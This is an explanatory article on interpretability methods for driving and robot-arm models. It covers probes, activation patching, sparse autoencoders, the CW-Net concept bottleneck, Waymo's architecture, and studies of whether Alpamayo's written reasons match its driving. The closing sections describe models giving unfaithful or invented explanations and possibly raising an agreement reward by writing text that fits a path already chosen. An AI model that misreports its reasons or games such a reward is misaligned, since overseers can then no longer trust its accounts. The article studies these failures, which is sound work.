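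### Finding information, and testing whether the model uses it

Edited images can show that the pedestrian affected the decision to brake, but not how the model turned the pixels into that decision. To study that, engineers need the model's internal values. They can train a *linear probe*, a simple classifier, on the values from one layer, for example to separate scenes with a pedestrian from scenes without one. If the probe succeeds, that layer contains the information in an easily readable form.

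Theodoridis and colleagues put probes at every stage of several vision-language models with under 4 billion parameters, small enough for the computers in cars. The probes could easily detect whether an object was present, from the middle of the image-processing part through to the last layer, but often could not detect which direction it faced at all. Results also got worse quickly as objects moved further away, which is a problem for driving.

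The probes helped sort the models' mistakes into two kinds. Theodoridis and colleagues call a mistake a *perceptual failure* when the information never reached the last layer, and a *cognitive failure* when it did but the model still answered wrongly. These models were answering questions, not steering, but Alpamayo's failure to brake for obstacles that were present in its internal data resembles a cognitive failure.

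Experiments on robots show that a model can contain information without using it. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, studied five VLAs that control robot arms. A probe could identify the kind of instruction each model had received with over 99% accuracy. Yet when the researchers told one model, π0.5, *not* to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 trials.

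*Activation patching* tests use directly. An engineer runs the model on two versions of a scene, one with the pedestrian and one without, and stores the internal values from both. The engineer then runs the empty scene again, but at one chosen layer $\ell$ and position swaps in the stored values from the scene with the pedestrian. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) defines the effect as the difference that the swap makes to some measure of the output. With planned braking $B$ as the measure, that is

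$$\text{effect}(\ell) = B_{\text{after swap at } \ell} - B_{\text{empty street}}$$

If the model plans no braking on the empty street but plans to brake at 2.5 m/s² after the swap, the values at that layer and position were enough to cause most of the braking.

Each measurement takes another full run of the model, so a complete map of one pair of scenes would take 32,000 runs for a network with 32 layers and 1,000 positions per layer. A positive result also identifies only a location, and the patched values there are a list of numbers in which several features probably overlap.

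### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small extra network that tries to separate those overlapping features. Engineers freeze the driving model, record its internal values $x$ at one layer over many scenes, and train the SAE to rewrite each $x$ as a combination of a few entries from a learned dictionary. An encoder $E$ turns $x$ into a code $z$ with one number per feature, and the dictionary $D$ turns the code back into an approximation of $x$. Training minimises the reconstruction error

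$$\|x - D\,E(x)\|_2^2$$

Without further restriction, the SAE could use every feature a little in every scene, and nobody could name any of the features. The *top-k rule* prevents this by keeping the $k$ largest numbers in the code and setting the rest to zero. If $k = 2$ and the encoder produces (2.0, 0.1, 0.9, −0.3, 0.4), the code becomes (2.0, 0, 0.9, 0, 0).

In the two-neuron example of superposition, a pedestrian and brake lights together produced the values (0.5, 0.87), which no one could interpret directly. If the SAE has learned the right three directions, the code (1, 1, 0) reproduces those values exactly and means "pedestrian, brake lights, no red light".

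People name the features after training, usually by looking at the scenes in which a feature is most active and deciding what those scenes have in common. The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features, so a feature may match no human idea, or several at once.

### A "car ahead" feature and an idle rear camera

In July 2026, Motzkus and Bernhard applied SAEs to GTRS and iPad, two driving models that are not VLAs. Both models generate many candidate trajectories, score each one and choose the best. They placed the SAE just before the scoring step, where a single list of numbers summarises the scene and the manoeuvre for each candidate. The recordings came from NAVSIM, a benchmark that uses real driving data to score planned paths on collisions, staying on the road, progress and similar criteria.

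The SAE chosen for GTRS had 256 features, of which 64 could be active at once. Grouping the features by when they were active gave recognisable clusters, such as intersections, straight roads, and following another vehicle. Several features responded to a car ahead but differed in how sensitive they were to its distance, type and colour.

How active a feature was did not show how it influenced the chosen path. In one scene, a feature for the yellow markings at left turns was highly active, presumably because a left turn was possible. But it counted against the chosen path, which went straight. An engineer who looked only at which features were active would have mistaken it for a reason to go straight.

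To connect features to scores, Motzkus and Bernhard used *circuit analysis*, which looks for the small part of a network responsible for a given output. GTRS suits this because it has a separate output, or *head*, for each criterion. They first estimated the effect of every feature $i$ on every head $h$ with a shortcut that avoids thousands of runs:

$$\alpha_{h,i} = \frac{\partial f_h(z)}{\partial z_i}\,(z_i - \bar{z}_i)$$

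This multiplies the head's sensitivity to the feature by the feature's distance from its average $\bar{z}_i$. For the most promising features, they then used actual activation patching, setting each feature to its average and measuring how much the head's output changed. They kept the links that were strong relative to the strongest link into the same head.

The "car ahead" features affected every head. When the analysis used trajectories that would have hit the car in front, the features had a much stronger effect on the collision heads, as they should. But one of the features, number 58, also influenced the traffic-light head. Motzkus and Bernhard attribute this to a correlation in the recordings, where a car close in front often appears at a junction or in a queue at a light. If they are right, GTRS's assessment of whether a path obeys the traffic lights depends partly on other cars, and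 it could be wrong when the car in front runs a red light.

They did not check this by editing a traffic light or a leading car out of the images. They also measured each link relative to others into the same head, so a link can pass the threshold in a head where every effect is small. The finding is still a good reason to test whether the model relies on a shortcut.

The result for iPad's rear camera is firmer because two tests agree, though either alone could mislead. Removing the camera's images left the SAE features unchanged, and Motzkus and Bernhard measured no gradient from the model's output back to the camera. On this training data, the model had learned to plan without the rear camera. They suspect that other models trained on NAVSIM have done the same. Counting the cameras on such a car would therefore mislead a customer about what its planner uses.

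### Switching off three features

Their most striking result is a repair. Feature 177 had a negative influence on several of GTRS's heads, and features 59 and 71 were closely correlated with it. Motzkus and Bernhard set all three to zero in every scene, without retraining anything:

| Score (higher is better) | All features on | Three features off |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |
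| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving in the correct direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Keeping a safe time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The model without the SAE scored 0.524. The fair measure of the improvement is therefore 0.069, not 0.096, because inserting the SAE had itself worsened the score by almost 0.03.

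Even 0.069 may overstate the benefit of switching features off. Motzkus and Bernhard trained twelve versions of the SAE on GTRS and recorded the driving score with each one inserted and no features switched off. A version with 1,024 features scored 0.552, which is 0.028 higher than the untouched model. This improvement came from slightly distorting the model's internal values, not from removing a harmful feature. They report no error bars, so it is hard to say how much of the remaining gain could have arisen in a similar way.

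The three features may also have raised the score by luck. Motzkus and Bernhard report the scores on NAVSIM's evaluation data and describe no separate data for picking the features. A set of 256 features contains about 2.8 million possible trios, and some will raise the score on any given collection of scenes by chance. Luck is a less likely explanation here because they chose their trio by circuit analysis rather than by trying every one. They could still easily have chosen the features on one set of drives, scored them on another, and compared them with trios picked at random.

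Slower driving very probably accounts for part of the gain in score. Progress fell by 16%, and Motzkus and Bernhard describe the altered model as more conservative. A car that covers less ground in the few seconds of a plan has fewer chances to leave the road or hit something, and the biggest improvement was in staying on the drivable area. To measure how much slower driving contributed, someone would have to make the original GTRS prefer its slower candidates, without the SAE, and see how far the score rose. NAVSIM also can't show whether the added caution is worthwhile, because the traffic in its recordings doesn't react to a slow car.

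A more basic problem with using the experiment to explain bad driving is that Motzkus and Bernhard do not say what features 177, 59 and 71 stand for. Their intervention improves the score, which is useful, but an engineer couldn't tell from it which situations the original model had misjudged.

### Do named features control the brakes?

Gagvani and colleagues tested feature names more closely, using their own planner. They trained an SAE with 384 features and used the edited images to find those that responded when a light turned red or when a stop sign or a pedestrian appeared. Then, without editing the images, they increased each feature's activation directly and measured the planned braking. If a feature represents a reason to stop, its response to the edits should agree with its effect on braking. The direction matched in 61% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. The correlation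 between the size of the response and the size of the effect was 0.172, so one accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the other.

Some features worked as controls. Turning up feature 137 increased braking in every scene tested. But its cluster had been labelled "high-speed straight driving", and few people would have guessed from that label that the feature affected braking.

Their analysis also measured how much of the SAE's activity came from the camera. They ran each of 9,000 images with three route commands and two motion histories, one stationary and one at about 6 metres per second. The image alone explained 14.3% of the variation in the features, and its interactions with the other inputs explained 18.5%. The remaining 67% came from the route command and the car's own motion. The exact split depends on the histories they chose, since a stationary car and a moving one differ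 a great deal. Even so, most of what an SAE finds at such a layer may concern what the car is already doing.

### Robot arms as a test of larger models

Neither of these driving studies examined a VLA. The nearest evidence is from 2026, when several groups applied the same tools to VLAs that control robot arms. The comparison is partly fair because these models also turn images and text into movement, and researchers can let them act and observe the results.

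Inserting a sparse autoencoder (SAE) into such a model can make it fail at its tasks. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs at four layers of OpenVLA, which completed 68% of its simulated tasks without them. The SAEs' reconstructions captured over 99% of the variation at three of the layers, but success fell to 0%, 0%, 0.2% and 34.8%. Grant and colleagues found the same collapse at every layer but the last. OpenVLA writes each movement as seven tokens, each chosen from 256 steps. A tiny error can change a token to the wrong step, and the errors build up as the arm moves. In Jin and colleagues' tests, π0.5, which generates smooth movements instead of tokens, was almost unaffected.

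A driving VLA that writes its path as text, as EMMA does, might be fragile in the same way, though nobody in these studies tried one. Jin and colleagues also used a gentler method, which keeps the model's original values and adds only the difference that an edit makes:

$$h' = h + D(z') - D(z)$$

Here $h$ is the original list of values, $z$ is its code and $z'$ is the edited code. If nobody edits a feature, the values stay the same. The same method would have prevented GTRS's loss of almost 0.03.

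With that method, they switched off single features and compared the results with those for features picked at random, a control that the GTRS experiment lacks. In OpenVLA, switching off a feature that changed at key moments of a task cut success by 19.2 percentage points on average, while switching off a random one made no real difference. The pattern did not hold in π0.5. In the part that processes images and language, no group of features lowered success by more than 2.8 points when switched off, but in the part that generates movement, removing almost any highly ranked feature brought success close to zero.

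Switching off a feature may not show why a model braked, whether the model carries on as before or stops working. If nothing changes, the model may hold the same information elsewhere, just as a car with two sufficient reasons to stop would still stop if one were removed. If the model stops working, the feature could be involved in everything it does. Grant and colleagues found that removing one feature had no effect in between 28% and 92% of the combinations of concept and task they examined. They also found that SAE settings that worked for one model did not necessarily work for another. Switching from an SAE that handled each moment separately to one trained on values averaged over time cut π0.5's success rate from 81% to 3%, but raised another model's from 51% to 80%.

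A feature with a convincing name may still be *memorised*, meaning tied to a particular episode or scene. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) inspected 120 randomly chosen features by hand and could interpret 95. They then trained a classifier to separate general features, such as one for grasping, from memorised ones. Depending on the model and its training data, it labelled 89% to more than 99% of the features as memorised. The classifier learned from only 30 hand-labelled examples, so the percentages are rough. The share was lowest for the model trained on the most varied data, which is somewhat encouraging for driving companies with very large fleets. NAVSIM, by contrast, contains many scenes from the same drives, and Motzkus and Bernhard worried that their own SAEs might memorise them.

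When Swann and colleagues amplified a general feature that was normally active just before a grasp, the robot arm hovered over the object and never picked it up. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* reports that adjusting internal directions for speed changed how a real robot arm moved. These results are evidence that a feature affects behaviour, but *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) warns that they are weaker evidence about how the model normally works. Different internal changes can produce the same behaviour, so the one an engineer finds may not be the one the model normally uses.

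Grant and colleagues found that internal values in π0.5 stood for a place, though they could plausibly have been labelled as a task such as "pick up the block". They recorded the values while the model did one task and inserted them while it faced the scene for another. In simulation, it followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. That result fits either label, so they repeated the experiment on a real arm and moved the block 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 trials, the arm went to where the block had been and closed its gripper on whatever was there, or on nothing. An engineer who finds a "pedestrian" feature in a driving model would need a similar check, moving the pedestrian along the kerb to see whether the feature follows the person or stays with the spot.

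## Can a driving model be built so that its decisions can be inspected?

Attribution maps, edited images and sparse autoencoders all start from a finished model, and engineers have to work out afterwards what its internal values mean. A developer can instead fix some of the meanings before training and make the model reach its decisions through them. One way to do this is a *concept bottleneck*, a layer that holds one number for each idea on a fixed list, such as "close to cyclist". It divides the model into two functions:

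$$c = g(x), \qquad y = f(c)$$

The first function, $g$, turns the sensor data $x$ into concept scores $c$, each between 0 and 1. The second, $f$, computes the decision $y$ from those scores alone. Training penalises errors in both:

$$L = L_{\text{decision}} + \lambda\,(L_1 + L_2 + \dots + L_n)$$

Here $L_i$ is the error in concept $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the concepts relative to the decision. People name a sparse autoencoder's features after training, but MIT's *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* (2026) notes that human experts usually define a bottleneck's concepts in advance.

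A bottleneck makes it much easier to test what caused a decision. Suppose a car brakes when its "approaching pedestrian" score is 0.9. An engineer can set that score to 0 and rerun $f$ to see whether the car still plans to brake, without editing the pedestrian out of the camera image. Because $f$ is usually a small network, a computer can also quickly test every combination of ten possible causes and detect cases where either of two causes would have been enough to make the car brake.

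### The Concept-Wrapper Network

Kenny, Tomov and Shah (2024) and their co-authors at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional put a version of this idea on a real car. Their Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, fits into an existing planner. *Nature* published the study in September 2026.

That planner condenses the car's surroundings into a list of numbers that people cannot read, and a final stage uses the list to choose a trajectory. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the researchers insert CW-Net before the final stage to convert the list into concept scores, which the final stage has to use in its decision. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* adds that this stage rates a set of possible trajectories. The scores also go to a display, so a safety driver can read "approaching stopped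 vehicle" while the car slows down.

The researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million driving scenes, each labelled with several concepts. At ten seconds a scene, one person would need 41 years of nonstop work to label them, so software probably produced most of the labels from rules about distance and speed. If so, someone had to set the cutoffs for those rules, such as how many metres count as "close".

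The team also trained CW-Net to copy the original planner's choices. This matters for the explanations as well as the driving, because if the wrapper corrected the planner's mistakes, its explanations would describe a different planner. The copy seems to be good. Tomov (2026) reports in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that CW-Net's driving ability differed from that of leading driving algorithms by less than 1%.

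### A cone and a cyclist

The team tried the system on a private track, with a safety driver at the wheel. The car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the cause. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. CW-Net's display indicated a stopped vehicle ahead, although there was none. Tomov says the planner was "hallucinating" the vehicle because of its training data.

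The engineers could have ruled out the cone by removing it, without any display. CW-Net added a suggestion of what to investigate next. It couldn't help them much beyond that, because a bottleneck makes only the second half of the planner readable. To learn why the first half detected a stopped vehicle on an empty stretch of track, they would need the kinds of tools described in the previous section.

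The second case is more worrying, because the car appeared to be driving correctly. It stopped every time it approached a cyclist, and the safety driver assumed that it was responding to the cyclist. But the score for "close to cyclist" stayed low. According to The Rundown, the researchers later found that the car's perception system had detected the cyclist, but the experimental planner wasn't set up to receive cyclists as an input. The planner chose paths that would have hit the cyclist, and a backup braking system overrode it when the car got too close. The low score had made the driver more cautious before anybody knew the full cause.

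CW-Net explains which trajectory the planner chose, but the car doesn't always follow that trajectory. In the cyclist test, the car braked without any concept triggering it, because the backup system is not part of the planner. This contradicts Tomov's claim in the same article that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it and the car can report which one.

The low score is also less impressive than it sounds, because CW-Net can use only the information the planner has. If the planner receives no information about cyclists, the display would probably have shown a low score next to any cyclist, on any road.

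CW-Net also misclassifies some concepts, according to validation results that The Rundown cites. Even if the planner had received cyclists as an input, a badly trained cyclist concept would have produced the same low score, and the wrapper could then have stopped the final stage from responding to cyclists. The driver was right to be more careful either way, but the engineers needed more information than the display gave them to find out what to repair.

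### Do the explanations help people predict the car?

The researchers also ran online studies, because two cases on a private track can't show that the explanations help people in general. In one study, according to The Rundown, nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts predicted the car's behaviour. A separate study of situational awareness had 99 participants after the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks. It compared concept explanations with information about the car's speed and steering. The explanations improved people's predictions, including during surprising events.

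Speed and steering make a sensible comparison, because almost any display might have helped more than no information at all. The result is therefore decent evidence that the concepts themselves were useful.

A person was driving when Motional made the public-road recordings in Las Vegas, so they aren't evidence of how the planner drives in traffic with CW-Net inserted. The participants were also watching recordings, whereas a supervising driver has to watch the road. The Rundown cites the researchers' project page, which says that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities and that a production display must avoid distracting them. Nobody has yet established whether the system reduces crashes. An engineer reviewing a log later has more time and may well get more out of the scores than a driver would.

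### What a list of concepts leaves out

The display can't show a cause by name if the list has no concept for it. Suppose the original planner brakes for dark shadows on the road, and the list has no concept for shadows. If the wrapped planner copies this behaviour, it has to do so through another concept, perhaps "approaching stopped vehicle". The phantom vehicle near the cone may have arisen this way. An active concept might be only the closest match on the list to whatever the planner was responding to.

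Concept scores can also carry information that their names don't mention, which researchers call *leakage*. Suppose the list has no concept for red lights. After training, "close to cyclist" might settle at 0.01 on an empty street with a green light, and at 0.03 on the same street with a red one. Both scores correctly mean that there is no cyclist, so the penalty for concept errors hardly differs between them. But the final stage could compute braking, in metres per second squared, as

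$$B = \min\big(3,\; 100\,(c - 0.01)\big)$$

This gives 0 at the green light, 2 at the red light and 3 when there really is a cyclist. The car would obey the lights, but at the red light its display would show a 3% chance of a cyclist and no other reason for stopping.

Something similar happens in image classifiers, where researchers have found that a bottleneck made of random concepts can be about as accurate as the best bottlenecks made of real ones. An accurate final answer is therefore not evidence that the model uses the concepts as their names suggest.

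Leakage also makes the figure of less than 1% hard to interpret. "Close to cyclist" doesn't specify which side the cyclist is on, and a planner needs that information to pass. If a planner restricted to such concepts drives almost as well as the original, there are at least three possible reasons. The list of concepts may be very well chosen. The final stage may get the missing details from the candidate trajectories it is rating. Or the concept scores may carry more information than their names suggest.

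Engineers could check for leakage by rounding every score to 0 or 1 and repeating the driving benchmark. Rounding would erase the difference between 0.01 and 0.03, so a planner that relied on that difference would perform worse. But rounding would also erase legitimate information, such as whether a cyclist is fairly close or very close. A drop in performance would therefore justify further investigation but wouldn't prove leakage.

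Motional's planner was also easier to investigate than a vision-language-action model (VLA) that goes from camera images to a path. Tomov describes the planner as an earlier experimental version with notable gaps. Because the car had a separate perception system, investigators could compare what that system detected with what the planner received, and so could tell that the cyclist was missing from the planner's input. This comparison isn't possible in a VLA without a separate perception system.

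The right place for the bottleneck is also less obvious in a VLA. In a planner that rates candidate trajectories, it fits naturally just before the rating, but a model such as EMMA uses the video at every step of writing its path. To make named concepts the only route from the images to the path, developers would have to block the later steps from using the video. The model would then lose any information that the concept list leaves out, and avoiding that kind of loss was one of the main reasons for abandoning object lists.

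### Object maps and other side outputs

A less restrictive design keeps the unnamed values and adds a *side output*, a readable result that the network produces alongside the trajectory. A map of the surrounding objects is a common example. The shared part of the network computes a list of numbers $h$, and two smaller networks use it separately:

$$\text{map} = D_{\text{map}}(h), \qquad \text{trajectory} = D_{\text{plan}}(h)$$

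Since the trajectory doesn't depend on the map, the map's designers don't have to anticipate everything the planner needs. Kenny and colleagues also describe a parallel variant of CW-Net, which treats the concepts similarly.

But this independence means that a correct map is weak evidence about the plan. Suppose $h$ has only two entries. The first is 1 if there is a pedestrian at the kerb, and the second is 1 if a car ahead has its brake lights on. The map network uses only the first entry, and the planning network uses only the second. When both cues are present, $h$ is (1, 1), the map shows the pedestrian, and the self-driving car brakes. An engineer could easily conclude that the model braked for the pedestrian. But when only the pedestrian is present, $h$ is (1, 0), and the self-driving car keeps going even though the map is still correct.

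Training on both outputs does not rule this out. The total loss is the trajectory error plus the map error. The map error trains the shared network to keep information about pedestrians in $h$, but neither error requires the planning network to use it. If the planner can match the recorded human driver using brake lights alone, it can ignore the pedestrian entry without increasing the loss.

Detection and planning can also be loosely connected in real models. When Li, Yu and colleagues tested VAD with blank images, object detection failed but the planned path survived. In Motional's cyclist example, detection worked but planning failed. The perception system there was separate from the planner, not a side output, but a screen showing its detections would have had the same weakness. It would have reassured a driver by showing the cyclist in the right place while the planner was choosing a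 path that led to a collision. The concept display was more useful because its scores came from inside the planner.

A pedestrian missing from the map isn't conclusive either, because the map network may have failed to extract information that the planning network used correctly. To find out whether the two networks agree for the same reason, engineers have to change the scene, for instance by removing the pedestrian in a simulator, and check whether the path changes along with the map.

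Side outputs are still useful. They give engineers a place to start after a failure, and they can improve the shared network during training by making it retain information about objects. A separate safety check can also use the map to reject a path that runs through a detected pedestrian, regardless of why the planner chose it.

### Waymo's three parts

Waymo's deployed system combines readable objects with learned values. It divides the work among three networks that the company trains together, and Understanding AI describes what each part does.

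The *sensor fusion encoder* handles situations where speed and precision matter most. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, gave the example of something appearing from behind a parked car, when "milliseconds really matter." The encoder matches lidar distance measurements to the corresponding pixels in the camera images and uses them to locate dozens of individual objects in three dimensions.

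A vision-language model that Waymo trained using Gemini handles scenes that require broader knowledge, such as a police officer directing traffic around a crashed vehicle. The car then has to follow the officer's hand signals and anticipate what the other drivers will do. Such models can be too slow for emergencies because they generate answers token by token. They can also misjudge where objects are or report objects that don't exist.

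The third part, the *world decoder*, uses the outputs of the other two to compute what the car should do. Because the three networks train together, the encoder learns which details of an object are useful for driving.

Waymo's diagram labels the encoder's output as objects and "sensor embeddings", which are learned lists of numbers. Understanding AI suspects that the objects resemble those in MoST, a research system Waymo published in 2024. MoST represents each object as a vector whose format is learned in training. Some of the numbers probably indicate whether the object is a fire truck or a stop sign, and others might record the position of a pedestrian's head, arms and legs. If Waymo's cars use something similar, an engineer can check that the encoder found the pedestrian at the kerb, but it would take more work to find out whether the vector also records that the pedestrian is looking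 at a phone.

Dolgov has a low opinion of single-network designs, partly for reasons of speed and accuracy, and Understanding AI adds that they are hard to validate. A company has to be able to prove that its system is safe, which is hard with a black box. Waymo's engineers know what each part of its system is for, so they can test the parts separately. For example, if they know which objects are in a scene, they can check whether the encoder identified all of them.

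This helps when something goes wrong. If the car fails to brake and the encoder's output is missing the pedestrian, engineers have a strong lead, much as they would in a modular pipeline. If the output includes the pedestrian, they can focus on the decoder and on what the vision-language model supplied. But both are large learned networks, and a correct list of objects doesn't prove that the decoder used it.

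Engineers also learn little about how the parts fail together by testing them separately. Suppose the encoder misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the vision-language model misses one in 100. If these misses were unrelated, both would miss the same pedestrian only once in 100,000. But both networks process camera images, and a pedestrian in dark clothes at night is harder for both to detect. In the worst case, the vision-language model would miss everyone the encoder missed, so both would miss one pedestrian in 1,000, a hundred times as many. Lidar should reduce this overlap, but engineers can measure the overlap only by testing both parts on the same scenes.

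Joint training also makes it harder to replace one part of the model. A network can represent the same information in many equivalent ways, so a retrained encoder might detect objects as accurately as the old one but encode them differently. A decoder trained with the old encoder would then decode them incorrectly. Even if the new encoder passes its own tests, engineers can't safely use it without testing the whole system again.

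### One network or several

Tesla and Wayve argue for a single network mainly on performance and simplicity. Alex Kendall, Wayve's chief executive, said the classical approach was to divide driving into many components and "largely hand-engineer them". Wayve argues that its single network adapts more easily to new cities and driving conditions. Understanding AI links both companies' confidence to the "Bitter Lesson", the idea that scaling up a simple design often works better than building in human knowledge.

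Kendall's criticism applies only partly to Waymo, because Waymo no longer designs the contents of its interfaces by hand. People still decided, though, that one part of the system should divide the scene into objects. Understanding AI points out that Waymo could remove that part if it proved unhelpful, and would then have a system much like Tesla's or Wayve's. Keeping the part is therefore unlikely to put Waymo at a serious disadvantage in driving, and removing it would take away the object list that makes the system easier to test.

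Systems described as single networks may also have separate parts. In a 2024 blog post, Wayve described an "Emergency Reflex subsystem" that could use additional kinds of sensor. A journalist at Understanding AI sees some resemblance to Waymo's encoder, and expects Wayve to add components that are easier to test, if it hasn't already, as it prepares to sell its system. Wayve has not fully disclosed its design, so this is an informed guess.

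Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov said in the interview quoted earlier that a few large components make development simpler, but that "there is no consensus yet if it should be one component." Comparing Waymo's cars with Tesla's won't give a clear answer. Only Waymo's have lidar, and each company trains on its own data, so a difference in driving could have several causes besides the number of networks.

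Engineers can test how inspectable a system is by changing a readable value inside it and checking whether the planned path changes as the value's name suggests. This is more useful than counting networks. A single network with a well-made concept bottleneck could pass the test, even if a system of three networks failed because its readable values were only side outputs.

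## When a driving model states its reasons, are they the real ones?

An engineer has to check a VLA's written reasoning before relying on it, even though such reasoning seems to make probes and concept displays unnecessary. In the kerb scene, the model might write "Slow down for the pedestrian entering our lane" and then plan to brake. The engineer would need to check whether a pedestrian is in fact entering the lane, whether the planned path slows down, and whether the sentence influenced the path.

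An explanation can describe the scene and the car's action correctly but still give the wrong reason for the action. Suppose the model brakes because the car ahead shows its brake lights, but its explanation cites a pedestrian who is also in the scene. The pedestrian is real and the car does brake, but the pedestrian isn't why. A *faithful explanation* gives the actual reason for the decision, not one that only sounds plausible.

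In 2026 several research groups ran these checks on Nvidia's Alpamayo models. They chose Alpamayo largely because Nvidia publishes the weights. Outsiders can't run these checks on the models in Waymo's or Tesla's cars.

### How Alpamayo-R1 produces a reason and a path

Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model with two main parts. A vision-language model takes in camera images and the car's recent motion and writes a sentence or two of reasoning, which Nvidia calls a Chain of Causation. A smaller network, the action expert, then computes the path. It starts from random numbers and refines them over five to ten steps into 64 pairs of values, each giving the acceleration and curvature for a tenth of a second. In Nvidia's timing test, the whole process took 99 milliseconds, including 70 for 40 tokens of reasoning and about 9 for the path.

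If $x$ stands for the images and recent motion, $r$ for the text and $\tau$ for the path, the model computes

$$p(r, \tau \mid x) = p(r \mid x)\; p(\tau \mid r, x)$$

The last factor contains $x$ as well as $r$. The action expert receives the model's internal values for the text, the images and the motion, so it could compute the whole path without using the text. Training determines how much the text affects the path.

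Driving recordings show what people did but not why, so Nvidia used training reasons that human annotators and OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote afterward for 700,000 video segments. The human annotators, who handled roughly a tenth of the segments, first listed possible causes from the two seconds before a decision, so that they wouldn't cite something that happened later. They then watched what the car did. They had to name the immediate cause, such as the stopped car ahead rather than the red light beyond it.

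These rules produce much more specific text than "drive carefully", but each reason is an observer's account of why a human driver acted. A model that imitates such accounts learns to write what an observer would find plausible, and it could do that without describing its own computation.

### Rewarding agreement

After this imitation stage, the text and the path could still contradict each other. In one of Nvidia's examples, the text correctly described stopping at a stop sign and then moving off, but the path stopped halfway and never resumed. Nvidia therefore added reinforcement learning. A large reasoning model graded each text from 0 to 5 against a reference. A separate rule converted the path into simple manoeuvres, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and compared them with the intended behaviour it extracted from the text. It gave a reward of 1 if the two matched in both speed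 and steering, and 0 otherwise.

Nvidia reports these results for a small version with 0.5 billion parameters:

| Training | Text quality (0–5) | Text and path agree | Path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Reward for text quality | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Reward for text quality and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Rewards for text quality, agreement and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

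When Nvidia rewarded only the quality of the text, the explanations got better but matched the driving less often. Adding a reward for agreement between the text and the driving fixed the mismatch. But the paper describes only one way of measuring agreement, so the score of 0.85 probably comes from the same rule that training rewarded. A model can also raise this score by learning to write text that fits the path it would have planned anyway.

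Writing reasons does seem to improve driving. In difficult scenes, Alpamayo's path error was 12% lower than that of a version Nvidia trained to output only paths. But Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish *functional* reasoning, which improves driving, from faithful reasoning. Practice at writing reasons could teach the network to represent pedestrians and traffic lights better, even if the path never depended on the sentence. The researchers had a person compare the texts of two Alpamayo versions, from before and after reinforcement learning, on 200 scenes. The paths often improved where the text had stayed the same or become worse.

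The studies below tested two public versions, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* that the Alpamayo-R1 they tested had only the imitation stage. Alpamayo 1.5, which Nvidia released in March 2026, also had reinforcement learning, so only results for 1.5 are evidence about whether Nvidia's remedy worked. Nvidia released a successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, in August, but none of these studies tested it.

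### Is the text true of the scene?

The lowest figure, an "overall fidelity" of 42.5%, comes from *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?* (2026). Mayumu, Deng and Mukala ran Alpamayo-R1 three times on each of 100 recorded clips. They searched the 300 texts for keywords and compared the objects mentioned with automatic labels of the cars, people, trailers and trams nearby. The overall figure is the average of the scores for objects (35.3%) and actions (49.6%).

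The object score is the number of objects that are both mentioned and present, divided by the number that are either mentioned or relevant. Suppose there is a car ahead, another in the next lane and a pedestrian on the pavement, and the text is "Keep distance to the lead vehicle." One of three relevant objects appears in the text, so the score is 33%. But this is a good explanation under Nvidia's labelling rules, because only the car ahead affects the driving.

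For the same reason, the paper's count of 94 "missed" pedestrians is hard to interpret. Mayumu and colleagues treated any pedestrian within 30 metres ahead of or behind the car and 15 metres to either side as relevant. That area includes many people a sensible driver would never mention. Their figure for invented objects is more informative. Of the 282 outputs they could check, 25 (8.9%) mentioned something that wasn't there.

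In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) collected 150 texts and paths from Alpamayo 1.5 as it drove in a simulator built from real recordings. Human annotators judged the texts without looking at the paths. They counted a text as reliable if its claims about the scene were correct, the manoeuvre it proposed was safe, and the reason it gave explained the manoeuvre.

They found 50 of the 150 texts unreliable. In 43 of these, a claim about the scene was wrong or had no visible support. In one text, the stated reason for keeping a distance was a vehicle "directly ahead in our lane", but that vehicle was in the next lane. Seven texts proposed something unsafe, such as moving left to overtake while a car was coming the other way.

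Reliability depended heavily on the manoeuvre. The texts were reliable in 61 of 75 cases for keeping the lane, 40 of 52 for following another car, 16 of 42 for changing lanes and 3 of 8 for yielding. They were least reliable in the situations where an engineer would most want an explanation. About a third of the texts were unreliable overall, but Yu and colleagues chose scenes for variety, so this is not an estimate of how often the text would be wrong on an ordinary drive. One person did most of the labelling, although a second annotator agreed on nine of the ten texts that both judged.

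Manalu and colleagues got a more encouraging result by editing images. They erased the object that each text gave as a reason from every camera view, along with its shadow and reflections, and ran the model again. They did this for 157 objects with Alpamayo 1.5 and 164 with Alpamayo-R1. None of the new texts referred to the erased object as if it were still there. So the objects the model mentions depend on the images, even though it may put a vehicle in the wrong lane.

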